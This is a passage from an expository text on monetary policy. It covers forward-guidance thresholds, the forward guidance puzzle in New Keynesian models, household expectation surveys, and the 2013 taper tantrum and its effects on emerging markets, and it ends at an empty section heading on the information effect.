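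Woodford thought Evans's proposal an important improvement because it told people what would decide when rates rose. But it took no account of how far inflation had fallen short of its target during the slump. In the simple model he and Eggertsson had used, a bank following the proposal would raise rates as soon as an ordinary inflation-targeting bank would, so even a fully believed commitment would do nothing to relieve the slump. He preferred a target path for prices, or for the money value of output, with the bank required to make up any shortfall. Robert Hall, who had once worked on targets for the value of output, replied that so many disturbances affect output over a few years that such a target seemed impractical. Frederic Mishkin worried that people would mistake a 3% threshold for a new inflation target.

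Whether the Fed promised any extra stimulus with its 2012 thresholds depends on what people thought it would otherwise have done. Suppose unemployment of 6.5% goes with output 2% below trend, and inflation is 2%. The Taylor rule gives 2 − 1 + 0 + 2, or 3%, so a rate of zero would be a large departure from the rule. But the last 2 in the formula is Taylor's estimate of the normal interest rate after inflation. If people thought this had fallen to −1%, the formula gives zero, and they learned from the threshold only what the Fed would have done anyway.

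The Bank of England adopted a threshold in August 2013, saying it would not raise its rate from 0.5% at least until unemployment fell from 7.8% to 7%, unless inflation or financial stability became a concern. Charles Bean, its deputy governor, explained that the Bank mainly wanted to clarify its reaction function and was not promising to keep rates low for longer than it would normally choose. The guidance was therefore closer to Delphic, despite the numerical threshold. The Bank had expected unemployment to take about three years to reach 7%, but by January 2014 the rate was 7.1%, and in February the Bank moved to vaguer guidance. The Fed dropped its own thresholds in March 2014, with unemployment at 6.7%. Both banks then kept their rates low for well over a year, because inflation was weak and the recovery incomplete. Neither had to hold its rate down when its normal reaction function clearly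 called for a rise, so the period does not show whether either would have kept a promise to do so.

### Whether the guidance helped, and what talk can do

Campbell, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes Since the Financial Crisis*, estimated how the American economy would have performed without Odyssean guidance. They fitted a New Keynesian model to data from 1993 to 2008. They measured guidance from 2009 to 2014 as the departures people expected from the Fed's pre-crisis reaction function, inferring those expectations from futures prices for up to eleven quarters ahead. They then simulated the same years in the model with a central bank that followed the old reaction function as closely as the zero lower bound allowed.

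In the model, the economy would have done better under the old rule in the years just after the crisis. From late 2011, soon after the Fed began to give dates, its guidance raised output and brought inflation closer to the target. Both results depend on the model's estimate of what the old rule would have prescribed in conditions it had never faced. The measure also counts any departure from the rule that investors expected, including those the Fed never meant to signal. In a model of this kind, guidance does harm when people expect higher rates than the rule would give, so the first result may mean that the vague early phrases left investors expecting the Fed to raise rates too soon.

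Dates could have helped on average while also discouraging some people, which would reconcile the timing in late 2011 with Woodford's criticism of dates. He had warned of what would happen if people took a later date as bad news. About a fifth of forecasters revised their views in the opposite way after the first date, and over a third did so after the last.

Neither Krugman nor Eggertsson and Woodford had explained how a bank gets people to expect the outcome it prefers. Marco Bassetto, whose 2016 model Campbell and colleagues summarise, studied when a bank's statements can matter if they are cheap talk, meaning that they are free to make and nothing enforces them. If the bank knows something about the economy that the public does not, it can convey that information at least roughly, which helps people make better decisions. If the bank and the public know the same things, an announcement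 cannot make any new outcome possible.

Bassetto's result is compatible with Delphic guidance from a well-informed bank, with statements that help people settle on one of several possible outcomes, as in Barro and Gordon's model, and with the bank explaining its own aims. Calomiris suggested that the Fed's statements had moved markets because they revealed how much its committee cared about unemployment, or what level of unemployment it thought normal. A central bank always knows more about these things than the public does, so it can tell people something useful without committing itself to a policy.

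## Why models overstated the power of promises: the forward guidance puzzle from 2012

By 2012 central banks were relying on statements about future interest rates, and economists could use New Keynesian models to estimate what a fully believed promise should achieve. The estimated effects were implausibly large. *The Forward Guidance Puzzle* (Del Negro, Giannoni and Patterson, 2012) used the New York Fed's model to study a promise to hold the policy rate at 0.25% until the middle of 2015. The model predicted that the American economy would grow at an annual rate of almost 9% in the following quarter. Either people do not plan and reason as the model assumes, or economists had simulated a promise that no central bank makes.

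### Why a distant cut looks so powerful

In the New Keynesian model, household spending follows this equation:

*x*(*t*) = *x*(*t*+1) − σ*g*(*t*)

Here *x*(*t*) is the percentage by which output exceeds the economy's capacity in quarter *t*, and *x*(*t*+1) is the percentage people expect for the next quarter. The real interest rate gap, *g*(*t*), is the policy rate minus expected inflation, minus the real rate that would keep output at capacity. The number σ measures how readily people shift spending between quarters when interest rates change. Households' spending today depends on the spending they expect next quarter because they prefer to keep spending steady.

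The same equation holds next quarter, so *x*(*t*+1) equals *x*(*t*+2) − σ*g*(*t*+1). Repeating the substitution until the policy is over gives

*x*(*t*) = −σ[*g*(*t*) + *g*(*t*+1) + *g*(*t*+2) + …]

Distant quarters count as much as near ones in this sum. Suppose σ is 1 and the bank promises to lower the real rate by one point, measured per quarter, for a single quarter. Output rises by 1% today whether the cut comes now or in five years. After an immediate cut, output is back to normal next quarter, but if the cut is five years away, output stays 1% higher the whole time, because people want to spend more by then and raise their spending early to avoid a jump. One person's extra spending is another's extra income, which pays for it.

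Inflation follows the price equation behind Ball's puzzle about disinflation, now with a weight β of about 0.99 on next quarter's inflation:

π(*t*) = βπ(*t*+1) + κ*x*(*t*)

where κ measures how strongly prices respond to output. Repeated substitution gives

π(*t*) = κ[*x*(*t*) + 0.99*x*(*t*+1) + 0.99²*x*(*t*+2) + …]

A cut made now raises only the first term of the sum. A cut promised for 20 quarters ahead raises 21 terms, and 1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99²⁰ is about 19, so the promise raises inflation today 19 times as much as the same cut made now. By the same formula, a cut promised for a century from now would raise it 98 times as much.

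These calculations assume that the real rate changes only in the quarter of the cut. But at the zero lower bound the policy rate stays fixed, so higher expected inflation lowers the real rate. People then spend more, which raises inflation again. Del Negro and colleagues report that Carlstrom, Fuerst and Paustian found that output and inflation explode in a standard model if the central bank pegs its rate at zero for eight or nine quarters. The Fed's January 2012 guidance covered a longer period, almost three years.

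### What forecasters made of the dates

Del Negro and colleagues used the monthly Blue Chip survey of economic forecasts to find out how much the Fed's dates had achieved. They took each forecaster's revisions from June 2008 to February 2015 and removed the part that economic data, asset prices and the forecaster's own earlier forecasts could explain. If the Fed had issued a statement that month, they attributed the rest of the revision to the statement.

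Growth forecasts moved very differently after the three dates were announced. Forecasters lowered their estimate of current growth by about 0.6 percentage points after August 2011, though the estimate is imprecise. They hardly changed it after January 2012, and raised their growth forecasts by about one point after September 2012. But the statements differed in more than their dates. In August 2011 the Fed described growth as considerably slower, while in September 2012 it promised easy policy for some time after the recovery strengthened and announced new bond purchases. Del Negro and colleagues therefore controlled separately for bond purchases and for the tone of each statement. On average, giving a date lowered the short-term rate that forecasters expected a year ahead by about 15 basis points, and raised their forecasts of growth and inflation by about 0.3 points each.

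In the New York Fed's model, the promise to keep interest rates low cut the expected rate at the end of 2014 by 15 basis points, but it raised growth in 2013 from 2.2% to 4.9% and inflation from 1.2% to 1.9%. The 2023 version of "The Forward Guidance Puzzle," by Del Negro and colleagues, found that the effects on forecasters' expectations were 28 times smaller for output and 8 times smaller for inflation than standard models imply.

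These ratios are less exact than they look. Del Negro and colleagues had only three dates and called some of their assumptions "admittedly heroic". The promise in the model lowered expected rates five to ten years ahead by much more than 15 basis points, so it was larger than the announcement they compared it with. The forecasts also measure only professionals' expectations, and households may have responded less.

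### Repairs to the model

Most proposed repairs give expected future output a weight *M* below 1 in the spending equation:

*x*(*t*) = *M x*(*t*+1) − σ*g*(*t*)

A cut promised for *T* quarters ahead then raises output today only *M*^*T* times as much as a cut made now. With *M* = 0.97 and *T* = 20, that is 54% as much. The effect on inflation shrinks less, because firms react at once to all the quarters of higher output. With the same numbers, the promise still raises inflation today 14 times as much as a cut made now.

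Del Negro and colleagues justified such a weight by giving people limited lifetimes. The standard model has one household that lives forever and receives all future income. In their model, each person has the same chance of dying in every period, and newcomers replace those who die. Some of the extra income that a promise will create therefore goes to people who are not yet in the economy, and nobody alive today spends in anticipation of that share. Each individual still plans much as before, but the distant future has less weight in the economy as a whole.

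McKay, Nakamura and Steinsson (2015), in *The Power of Forward Guidance Revisited*, dropped the assumption that households can insure themselves against any loss of income and borrow freely. In their model, people's earnings vary unpredictably and nobody can go into debt, so everyone wants some savings in reserve. People are reluctant to spend more now because rates will be low in five years, since they would have to run down that reserve in the meantime. McKay and colleagues simulated a promise to lower the real rate by 50 basis points for one quarter, 20 quarters ahead. Output today rose by 0.10%, compared with 0.25% when households could insure themselves fully, and inflation rose by 0.30 points instead of 0.74.

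The size of the reduction depends on how much people have saved and how risky their earnings are. When McKay and colleagues gave households more savings, the promise raised output today by 0.145%, and when they made earnings riskier, it raised output by 0.048%. The reduction also depends on who receives the extra income from a boom. If the boom replenished everybody's savings as fast as they spent them, people would have no reason to hold back. In this model, highly skilled people, who already have more savings, gain most from higher wages. Iván Werning has argued that uninsured risk does not by itself weaken forward guidance, which is compatible with McKay and colleagues' result if the distribution of the gains accounts for much of the reduction.

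In both of these models, everybody still hears the promise and knows that everybody else has heard it. Angeletos and Lian (2018), in *Forward Guidance without Common Knowledge*, removed that assumption. Much of a promise's power comes from what people expect others to do. A shop raises its prices now if it expects its customers to spend more and its suppliers to charge more, and the suppliers are making the same guess about their own suppliers. A little doubt at each step weakens the promise's effect, and a promise about the distant future depends on more steps. If each step passed on 95% of the effect, 36% would remain after 20 steps. Each household may still respond fully to the lower rate it expects for itself. This is close to Morris and Shin's account of traders who guess one another's estimates, except that here the uncertainty reduces the effect of a public announcement.

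Xavier Gabaix assumed instead that both households and firms pay less attention to events the further in the future they are. Mariana García-Schmidt and Michael Woodford assumed that people start by expecting the economy to carry on as usual, then work out only some of the consequences of everyone else's reaction. People would reach the fixed point of rational expectations if they never stopped reasoning.

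*Coherence without Rationality at the Zero Lower Bound* (2022) gives an exact condition for limited foresight to remove the puzzle. Let *M* be the weight that households give to next quarter's output and *F* an extra weight that firms put on next quarter's inflation. If households take full account of expected inflation, a promise has no more effect the further away it is when

(1 − *M*)(1 − β*F*) > κσ

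With rational expectations, *M* and *F* are both 1, so the left side is zero and the puzzle always appears. Suppose that β is 0.99 and κσ is 0.01. If only households are short-sighted, *F* = 1 and the left side can never exceed 0.01, so the puzzle remains however little they look ahead. If *M* and *F* are both 0.9, the left side is 0.0109, which is just large enough to remove the puzzle. Changing only how the model treats household spending may therefore make the predictions smaller without removing the pattern.

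A central bank may also be unable to control what people expect its interest rate to be many years from now. In *The Limits of Forward Guidance*, Campbell, Ferroni and colleagues estimated a model in which the Fed communicates imperfectly, and found that it has little influence over expectations at the horizons where the puzzle arises. But the ten-year yield fell by 23 basis points in the two days after the Fed first attached a date to its guidance in August 2011, though pessimism about the economy or a lower term premium could also explain that.

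Del Negro and colleagues thought that many of these explanations were plausible and that several contributed. But the explanations lead to similar predictions for total output, so the economy's response to a few announcements can't show which of them is right.

### A promise that no bank had made

In *The Forward Guidance Puzzle Is Not a Puzzle*, Eggertsson and Schüle (2024) defend the standard model by arguing that the usual experiment contains a second promise that economists had overlooked. The bank promises to cut rates in, say, five years, and also to ignore inflation and output until then. In their full model, when the bank promises a one-point cut 20 quarters ahead, the real rate at the time of the announcement is nearly 10 points below what a Taylor rule would give. No central bank since the 1930s has made such a commitment, and people would have had no reason to think the Fed was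 making one in 2012.

If the bank follows a Taylor rule until the promised cut, it raises its rate as soon as the promise starts to push up spending and inflation. Eggertsson and Schüle solve a simplified version in which β is zero, so inflation depends only on current output. With their parameter values, the effect on output today falls by about a fifth for every quarter the cut is delayed. A cut promised for 20 quarters ahead raises output today by about 1% as much as an immediate cut.

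The zero lower bound makes their argument harder, because people naturally expect a bank that is stuck at zero to stay there. Eggertsson and Schüle simulated a six-quarter slump with output 1% below capacity. Promising four more quarters at zero raised output by about 7% and inflation by about 3 points, if the bank also kept its rate at zero throughout the slump. But a promise that powerful ended the slump at once, so a Taylor rule would have had the bank raise its rate immediately. If the bank did so, output was close to capacity and inflation rose by about half as much.

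Eggertsson and Schüle looked for a test in the 1930s, when American policymakers seemed willing to let prices rise a long way. In 1933 President Roosevelt took office, left the gold standard and set out to return prices to their 1926 level. In 1934 he nominated Marriner Eccles, who favoured an active response to the Depression, to head the Fed. Officials began to worry about inflation in 1937 and signalled tighter policy, then reversed course in 1938. Short-term rates were near zero throughout. Eggertsson and Schüle used two-year bond yields to estimate how much longer investors expected rates to stay there after each policy shift, and compared the result with the number of months their model needed to reproduce the change in output.

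| Change of policy | Extra months at zero implied by bond yields | Extra months the model needs | Actual change in output | Change in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roosevelt takes office, 1933 | 4 | 6 | +8% | +9% |
| Eccles nominated, 1934 | 9 | 10 | Growth for nearly three years | +25% |
| Tightening, 1937 | −8 | −8 | −18% | −21% |
| Reversal, 1938 | 6 | 5 | +11% | +12% |

The last two columns agree because Eggertsson and Schüle chose the months to fit output. The real test is the two columns of months, which agree quite well. But policymakers changed much else at the same time. Roosevelt, for example, ran large deficits and encouraged firms to raise prices. Inflation in 1933 and 1934 also rose far more than the model predicted. The episodes show that very large responses to a change of regime are possible, but not how much of each response came from expected interest rates.

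Eggertsson and Schüle accept that the Fed's guidance after 2008 had modest effects. They disagree with Del Negro and colleagues about which policy to simulate in the model. Their objection is persuasive, since the Fed's December 2012 thresholds openly left it free to raise rates if expected inflation went above 2.5%. But it does not show that people reason as the model assumes, because the response would also have been small if most people had not noticed the announcement.

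In *Should We Be Puzzled by Forward Guidance?* (2020), Bundick and Smith defended the model on different grounds. They measured how futures prices moved on Fed meeting days and traced what happened to output afterwards, concentrating on December 2008 to December 2015. An announcement that lowered the expected rate a year ahead by 4 basis points raised output by about 0.15% at the peak of the effect, or 3.8 basis points of output for each basis point of interest. Older studies of ordinary rate changes implied a ratio between 3 and 5. A standard model gave 3.5, but Bundick and Smith had estimated its parameters to fit the same response, and the margin of error was wide.

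Bundick and Smith estimate that a fall of 15 basis points would raise output by about 0.6%. In the New York Fed's model, output was more than 4% higher by the end of 2013. Bundick and Smith therefore support the standard model for guidance about the next one to three years, but they concede that the effects it predicts keep growing as a cut moves further away, which they regard as a possible flaw. But D'Amico and King (2015), in *What Does Anticipated Monetary Policy Do?*, found in data on survey forecasts that the effects on inflation and activity also grew as guidance reached further ahead.

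### Whether households listen

Randomised trials measure people's beliefs directly, whereas economists on both sides of this argument mostly infer them from forecasts, bond prices or output. In these trials, researchers ask people what they expect, give a randomly chosen group some information, and ask everyone again. If someone first expects inflation of 8%, then learns that the Fed aims for 2% and changes the answer to 4%, one third of the original gap remains. Researchers compare this fraction with the same measure for the group that received nothing to see how much the information changed expectations.

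Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber ran such a trial with nearly 20,000 Americans and eight kinds of information about inflation. Reading the Fed's statement changed people's expectations by about as much, on average, as being told its inflation target. Reading news articles about the Fed's latest meeting had half the effect. The changes in expectations also affected what people later spent. In a presentation of the results, Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2024) called the effect on beliefs very powerful because people who received information held on to their earlier views much less than the others did.

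A strong effect in a trial is evidence against the standard model. The Fed had published its 2% inflation target in 2012, so people who followed the Fed closely would have learned nothing from hearing it again. Households evidently respond when someone tells them the facts, which they had mostly not taken in before. The weaker effect of news articles also matters, because most people hear about the Fed only through the news.

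Trials have also tested how people respond to actual rate decisions. In online surveys run right after five of the Fed's rate rises in 2022, telling people about the latest rise lowered the inflation they expected over the next five years by 0.17 to 2.18 percentage points, depending on what the researchers told them. That range is hard to reconcile with any model that treats a rate decision as a single piece of news with a single meaning.

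Households may also draw the opposite conclusion to the one in the model. Grigoli, Sandri and colleagues (2026), in *Monetary Policy According to Households*, surveyed over 25,000 Americans in November 2024 and surveyed some of them again three months later. They asked people to imagine that the Fed had raised or lowered its rate by one, two or five points. They also gave some respondents facts about one of eight subjects, such as wages, mortgage rates or consumer prices, to see how changing their expectations about it affected their spending plans.

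The households that Grigoli and colleagues surveyed expected a higher policy rate to raise inflation, apparently because firms and consumers would pay more to borrow, and to have little effect on their wages. They planned to spend less after a rate rise, as the New Keynesian model predicts, but mainly because they expected higher inflation. In the model, higher expected inflation leads people to spend more, which is why a promise of low rates reinforces itself at the zero lower bound. Among these households, higher expected inflation would dampen a boom instead of amplifying it.

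The 2022 trials seem to contradict these answers, since people who learned of an actual rate rise lowered their inflation forecasts. One difference is that the Fed was then publicly raising rates to bring inflation down, and people may have taken the news as a sign that it was serious. The method also differed, and people may not react to an imaginary rate rise as they would to a real one.

In *Information Treatments, Hypotheticals, and Event Studies*, Binder, Georgarakos and colleagues (2026) compared the methods around a single decision, the Fed's rate cut of September 2025. Before the meeting, they asked people to imagine one of five outcomes, from a cut of half a point to a rise of half a point. Afterwards, they asked for new forecasts and told a randomly chosen part of the group what the Fed had decided. For the event study, they compared people's forecasts before and after the announcement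 without giving them any information. When she registered the study, Binder planned for about 4,800 respondents before the meeting and 2,100 after it.

With all three methods, people associated a rate cut with lower inflation, lower unemployment and a stronger economy, which agrees with Grigoli and colleagues about the direction of the effect on inflation. But imaginary decisions changed expectations substantially more than the real one did. The gap shrank when Binder and colleagues looked only at people in the trial for whom the decision was news and, in the event study, which compared forecasts before and after the announcement, only at people who knew about it. The people left out therefore accounted for much of the smaller response to the real decision. In an earlier version, Binder and colleagues also reported that people who reacted more to the imaginary decisions reacted more to the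 real one, so answers to hypothetical questions contain information about how people behave.

Christopher Roth, Mirko Wiederholt and Johannes Wohlfart (2023) used survey answers instead of the model's assumption about expectations. According to Grigoli and colleagues, the three asked people what they would expect under different Fed policies and put the answers into a model of households with different incomes and savings. In that model, forward guidance had a plausible effect on spending. The effect may still be larger than a real announcement would achieve, because this survey also relied on imagined policies, which moved expectations too much in Binder and colleagues' comparison.

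## The 2013 taper tantrum

Economists were still asking why promises of low interest rates had achieved so little when the Fed pushed long-term rates up sharply without withdrawing any of those promises. In September 2012 it had begun buying $40 billion of mortgage bonds a month, and in December it added $45 billion a month of government bonds, according to MPR News' *Fed suggests it's closer to slowing bond purchases* (2013). The Fed bought the bonds to push down the term premium. In earlier rounds it had announced a total in advance, but this time it said only that it would continue until the outlook for jobs had improved substantially, so investors had to guess when it would stop. Between May and September 2013, talk of a taper, or gradual reduction in the purchases, helped raise the yield on ten-year government bonds by a percentage point. Journalists called the episode the taper tantrum.

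### From May to December 2013

On 22 May Ben Bernanke told Congress that the Fed might slow its purchases within "the next few meetings", earlier than many investors had assumed. He gave a rough timetable at a press conference on 19 June. If the economy developed as expected, the Fed would start to buy less later that year and stop around mid-2014. He expected unemployment to have fallen from 7.6% to about 7% by then, Carrier Management (2013) reported. Bond yields reached their highest level in 15 months, according to Business Recorder, and the S&P 500 fell 2.5% the next day.

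Most investors expected the Fed to make its first cut in bond purchases in September. On 18 September the Fed surprised them by continuing to buy $85 billion a month, and share prices rose. It announced the first cut three months later. The table gives the ten-year Treasury yield at the close of trading.

| Date in 2013 | Event | Yield the day before | Yield that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Bernanke's testimony | 1.94% | 2.03% |
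| 19 June | Timetable for the taper | 2.20% | 2.33% |
| 5 September | Highest yield of the summer | | 2.98% |
| 18 September | No change in purchases | 2.86% | 2.69% |
| 18 December | Purchases cut to $75 billion a month | 2.85% | 2.89% |

The September decision concerned a small amount of stimulus. In *Thoughts on unconventional monetary policy*, a speech he gave as a Fed governor, Powell (2013) cited an estimate from the Fed's main model that $500 billion of purchases lowers unemployment by about 0.2 percentage points after three years. Starting the same taper three months earlier would have reduced total purchases by three months' worth, or $255 billion, which by that estimate would have left unemployment about 0.1 points higher.

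The committee still found the decision difficult, because officials on both sides thought the Fed's credibility was at stake. Some argued that the conditions Bernanke had set out in June were now met and that investors expected a cut in asset purchases, so a delay would leave people less sure how the Fed would respond to economic conditions. Others replied that recent data had been disappointing and that the Fed had promised to follow the data. Several members considered the decision "a relatively close call", according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2013) for September.

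Investors who expected the Fed to cut its bond purchases in September sold bonds, which raised mortgage rates. This helped to prevent the cut, as the Federal Reserve (2013) cited tighter financial conditions in its September statement as a risk to the recovery. By the end of October the ten-year yield had fallen to about 2.5%, and the Fed dropped the warning. Bernanke and Woodford had found a similar difficulty in targeting private forecasts: an expected taper raises yields, which weakens the case for a taper. This effect cannot have been decisive, however, because the yield was as high on the eve of the December meeting as it had been in September. The Fed went ahead in December because unemployment had fallen to 7% and officials were more confident that it would keep falling.

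### How news about purchases became news about rates

The Fed regarded bond purchases and the policy rate as separate instruments, and believed that long-term rates depend mainly on how many bonds it holds. Its holdings would keep growing during a taper, only more slowly, so Bernanke compared the taper to easing off a car's accelerator without touching the brake. The Bond Buyer's *Bernanke* (2013) reported that he drew a sharp distinction at the June press conference between ending the purchases and raising the policy rate. The thresholds of December 2012 still applied, and he said a considerable time would pass between the last purchase and the first rate rise.

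That assurance also linked asset purchases to interest rates. If the first rate rise comes a fixed time after the last purchase, an earlier end to purchases means an earlier rate rise. The Fed had not said how long the wait would be, so investors had no firm reason to expect a longer one when Bernanke brought the end of purchases forward.

Investors could also treat the taper as evidence about the committee's patience. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that the committee is impatient and will raise rates in the middle of 2014, and a 70% chance that it is patient and will wait until the end of 2015. Suppose also that an impatient committee is four times as likely as a patient one to announce an early taper. By Bayes' rule, an early announcement then raises the chance that the committee is impatient to 1.2/(1.2 + 0.7), or 63%. The expected date of the first rise moves about six months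 closer, although the Fed has not changed its guidance on rates.

Some officials had foreseen this. According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2013) for June, several worried that people would take even a conditional plan to slow purchases as the first step towards ending easy policy. Some suggested tying purchases to specific numbers, as the Fed had done for the policy rate. Others thought this might limit the committee's flexibility or confuse the public, and most preferred to let Bernanke explain the plan.

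### Expected rates or the term premium

Market interest rates for overnight borrowing two to three years ahead rose by 25 to 40 basis points between the early May and mid-June meetings. Yet a New York Fed survey just before the June meeting found that primary dealers, the large banks and brokers that trade with the Fed, had hardly changed their expectations about the first rate rise. Fed staff attributed the rise in market rates partly to higher expected policy rates and partly to a higher term premium, but did not say how much each contributed. The inflation rate implied by bond prices fell, so this was not an inflation scare like those Volcker faced.

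Later in June, Powell said the market's reaction was larger than any reasonable reassessment of policy could justify. Fifteen of the committee's 19 participants expected the first rate rise in 2015 or 2016, while some market prices implied 2014. Investors had other reasons to expect higher rates. Economic news had been somewhat better than expected, and some committee members took the rise in share prices as a sign of growing confidence in the recovery.

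An earlier first rate rise can explain only part of the increase in the ten-year yield. Suppose investors expect the policy rate to stay at zero for two years, then rise by one point a year until it reaches 4%. If they then expect every rate rise to come six months sooner, the average rate over ten years increases by 0.5 × 4/10, or 0.2 points. Even if they expected the Fed to start raising rates immediately, the average would increase by only 0.8 points. The ten-year yield rose by one point, so investors must also have expected a higher long-run policy rate or demanded a higher term premium.

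Economists mostly attribute the rise in yields to the term premium. Tobias Adrian, Richard Crump and Emanuel Moench of the New York Fed built a widely used model that splits a yield into expected short rates and the term premium, and in its estimates most of the rise came from the premium. The model estimates expected short rates from the past behaviour of rates, which had rarely stayed near zero for years, so its split is less reliable for 2013 than for most periods.

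The dealer surveys support the same conclusion. In September, dealers expected much the same path for the policy rate as in July, although the path implied by market prices had become notably steeper. But the surveys miss the most important weeks. Dealers answered the June survey before Bernanke's press conference on 19 June, so the surveys don't show how far they revised their forecasts in the days after it.

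### Investors who had to sell

In *Challenges for monetary policy communication*, a May 2014 speech, Fed governor Jeremy Stein explained how bond prices can fall when the typical forecast has hardly moved. The most optimistic investors often set the price of a bond because they are willing to buy the most and to borrow to do so. Stein argued that an announcement can have a large effect even if it only confirms what the median investor expected, because it rules out the extreme outcomes that the optimists had bet on and forces them to sell to people who value the bonds less.

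Borrowing makes the sales larger. Suppose a fund has $1 million of its own money and has borrowed $9 million to hold $10 million of ten-year bonds. If the yield rises by half a point, the bonds lose about 4.5% of their value, or $450,000. The fund now has $550,000 of its own, and if its lenders still limit its holdings to ten times its own money, it must sell about $4 million of bonds. Its sales push yields up further, which may force other funds to sell.

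Stein noted that such an effect is likely to be stronger after a quiet period, and in early May 2013 option prices implied unusually small movements in long-term interest rates. The Fed's surveys of dealers fit his account. In June, about a quarter of dealers reported that hedge funds had been borrowing more. In September, dealers reported on balance that hedge funds had reduced their borrowing, and more dealers reported a reduction by real estate investment trusts, many of which borrow to buy mortgage bonds. Dealers also said that trading had become harder in several bond markets between May and early July.

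Michael Feroli, Anil Kashyap, Kermit Schoenholtz and Hyun Song Shin argued in *Market Tantrums and Monetary Policy* that investors who had not borrowed could cause a similar rush. They presented the report in February 2014 at the USMPF, an annual conference on monetary policy. Clients judge fund managers against one another. When rates are very low, managers buy riskier bonds for extra yield, but none wants to be the last to sell when rates start to rise. If enough of them expect the others to sell, they all sell. Limits on borrowing would do little to prevent this kind of rush. Stein (2014), in *Comments on "Market Tantrums and Monetary Policy"*, wrote that one of the report's main messages was that policymakers should watch these managers as well as banks and other borrowers.

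The reaction to Bernanke's next appearance before Congress, in July, is consistent with both accounts. He repeated that the pace of purchases would depend on the economy and, according to The Bond Buyer, said that a "potentially lengthy period" would separate the last purchase from the first rate rise. Ydstie of NPR reported that the message was much the same as a month earlier but that markets hardly reacted. Ydstie thought Bernanke had found the right words, but the investors most exposed to higher yields may already have sold.

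### The effect on emerging economies

The Fed sets policy for the United States, but from 2009 investors had put large sums into emerging economies, where interest rates were higher. In June 2013 they rapidly withdrew money from mutual funds that held emerging-market assets. In August the pressure shifted to currencies, and those of India, Indonesia and Turkey fell notably against the dollar. The Indian rupee went from about 55 to the dollar in May to about 68 at the end of August, losing almost a fifth of its dollar value.

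Losses of that size explain why a one-point rise in American yields could have such an effect. If an Indian government bond paid 7.5% and an American one 2%, an American investor earned an extra 5.5% a year by holding the Indian bond. A 20% fall in the rupee wiped out more than three years of that extra interest. Investors who expected others to sell therefore had good reason to sell first.

Several governments and central banks defended their currencies by raising interest rates, buying their own currency or tightening controls on capital. Indonesia's central bank raised its policy rate from 5.75% in early June to 7.25% in mid-September, although growth was slowing. India raised the rate on emergency loans to its banks by two percentage points and limited how much money residents could send abroad. Mexico's central bank instead cut its rate because the economy was weak. In September the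 Fed's staff counted financial stress in emerging economies among the risks to the American recovery.

Economists disagree about why some countries suffered more than others. Barry Eichengreen and Poonam Gupta compared changes in exchange rates, currency reserves and share prices from April to August 2013. They found that low public debt, small budget deficits, large reserves and fast growth had not protected countries. Countries with large financial markets came under more pressure, probably because investors in a hurry to reduce their risk sell where they can find buyers. Shaghil Ahmed, Brahima Coulibaly and Andrei Zlate, economists in the Federal Reserve System, found instead that markets fell less in countries with stronger economies, and that investors began to distinguish between countries early in the episode. Prachi Mishra and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund studied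 daily prices around the Fed's announcements and also found that the currencies of stronger economies fell less. They found that countries with deeper financial markets did better, which is hard to reconcile with Eichengreen and Gupta's finding about large markets.

The dispute matters because a country can reduce its deficits or build up reserves, but it would hardly want a smaller financial market. The studies agree that countries suffered more if their currencies had risen beforehand. Eichengreen and Gupta found the greatest damage where the trade position had also worsened while the Fed was buying bonds, and Ahmed and his colleagues found more damage where capital inflows had also been larger. Each study covers a few dozen countries at most, so its results on the other questions depend on which countries it includes and how it measures the pressure on them.

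### What the Fed changed

When the Fed announced the first cut in purchases on 18 December, it also strengthened its guidance on interest rates. It now expected to keep the policy rate near zero "well past" the time when unemployment fell below 6.5%, especially if inflation stayed under 2%. Fifteen of 17 officials expected no rate rise before 2015. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Bernanke's Press Conference* (2013), Bernanke said that nothing in the decision was intended to make policy less supportive. He expected similar cuts at most meetings in 2014, but the Fed could skip one if the economy weakened.

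Even then, Bernanke told a reporter that the Fed could stop its purchases if the economy disappointed and increase them if it grew faster, which was the reverse of the policy. The Fed corrected this in a footnote to the transcript. Investors evidently understood what he meant, since share prices rose and the ten-year yield moved by only four basis points.

The stronger guidance may partly explain this calm, but investors had also had seven months to prepare, and yields were already high. The calm did not last everywhere. In January 2014 Turkey's central bank raised its main lending rate from 4.5% to 10% to stop a fall in the lira that a political scandal had made worse.

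The Fed ended its purchases in October 2014 and first raised the policy rate in December 2015, so the "considerable time" turned out to be 14 months. It prepared the next step even more openly, publishing a schedule in June 2017 for reducing its bond holdings, with monthly limits in dollars. Ten-year yields rose only slightly between then and October, when the reductions began. Janet Yellen, who had succeeded Bernanke, had said she hoped the process would be as dull as watching paint dry. Because of its experience in 2013, the Fed gave months of notice before it next slowed its purchases, in 2021, and stated that the timing of the taper was not a signal about interest rates.

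## What a rate decision tells people about the economy: the information effect

In 2013 investors treated a decision about bond purchases as news about future interest rates, and people can also treat a decision about interest rates as news about the economy. When a central bank raises its rate unexpectedly, a firm may expect more expensive loans and weaker sales, or it may suppose that the bank has seen signs of a boom. The information effect is the change in people's view of the economy caused by what a policy decision seems to reveal. If the effect is strong enough, a rate cut meant to encourage people will make them more pessimistic. Economists have argued since 2000 about whether the Fed's decisions have this effect.

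### Measuring a surprise

The Fed usually changes its rate for a reason, so comparing the economy before and after a cut mixes the effect of the cut with the effect of whatever prompted it. Economists therefore study policy surprises, which are changes in market interest rates in a short window around an announcement, usually from ten minutes before it to twenty minutes after. If a futures contract implies a rate of 4.08% at the start of the window and 4.13% at the end, the surprise is five basis points. In principle, the starting rate already reflects everything that was public at the time. Nakamura and Steinsson (2013), in *High Frequency Identification of Monetary Non-Neutrality*, combined the changes in five futures contracts covering roughly the next year, so their measure also includes surprises about the Fed's plans.

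Policy surprises are small, with a standard deviation of about five basis points. Economists cannot detect the effect of such small surprises on output because so much else affects output over the following year. They look instead at things that respond quickly, such as bond prices and forecasts. Most of the forecasts come from the monthly Blue Chip survey of about 50 teams of forecasters.

### Forecasts that move the wrong way

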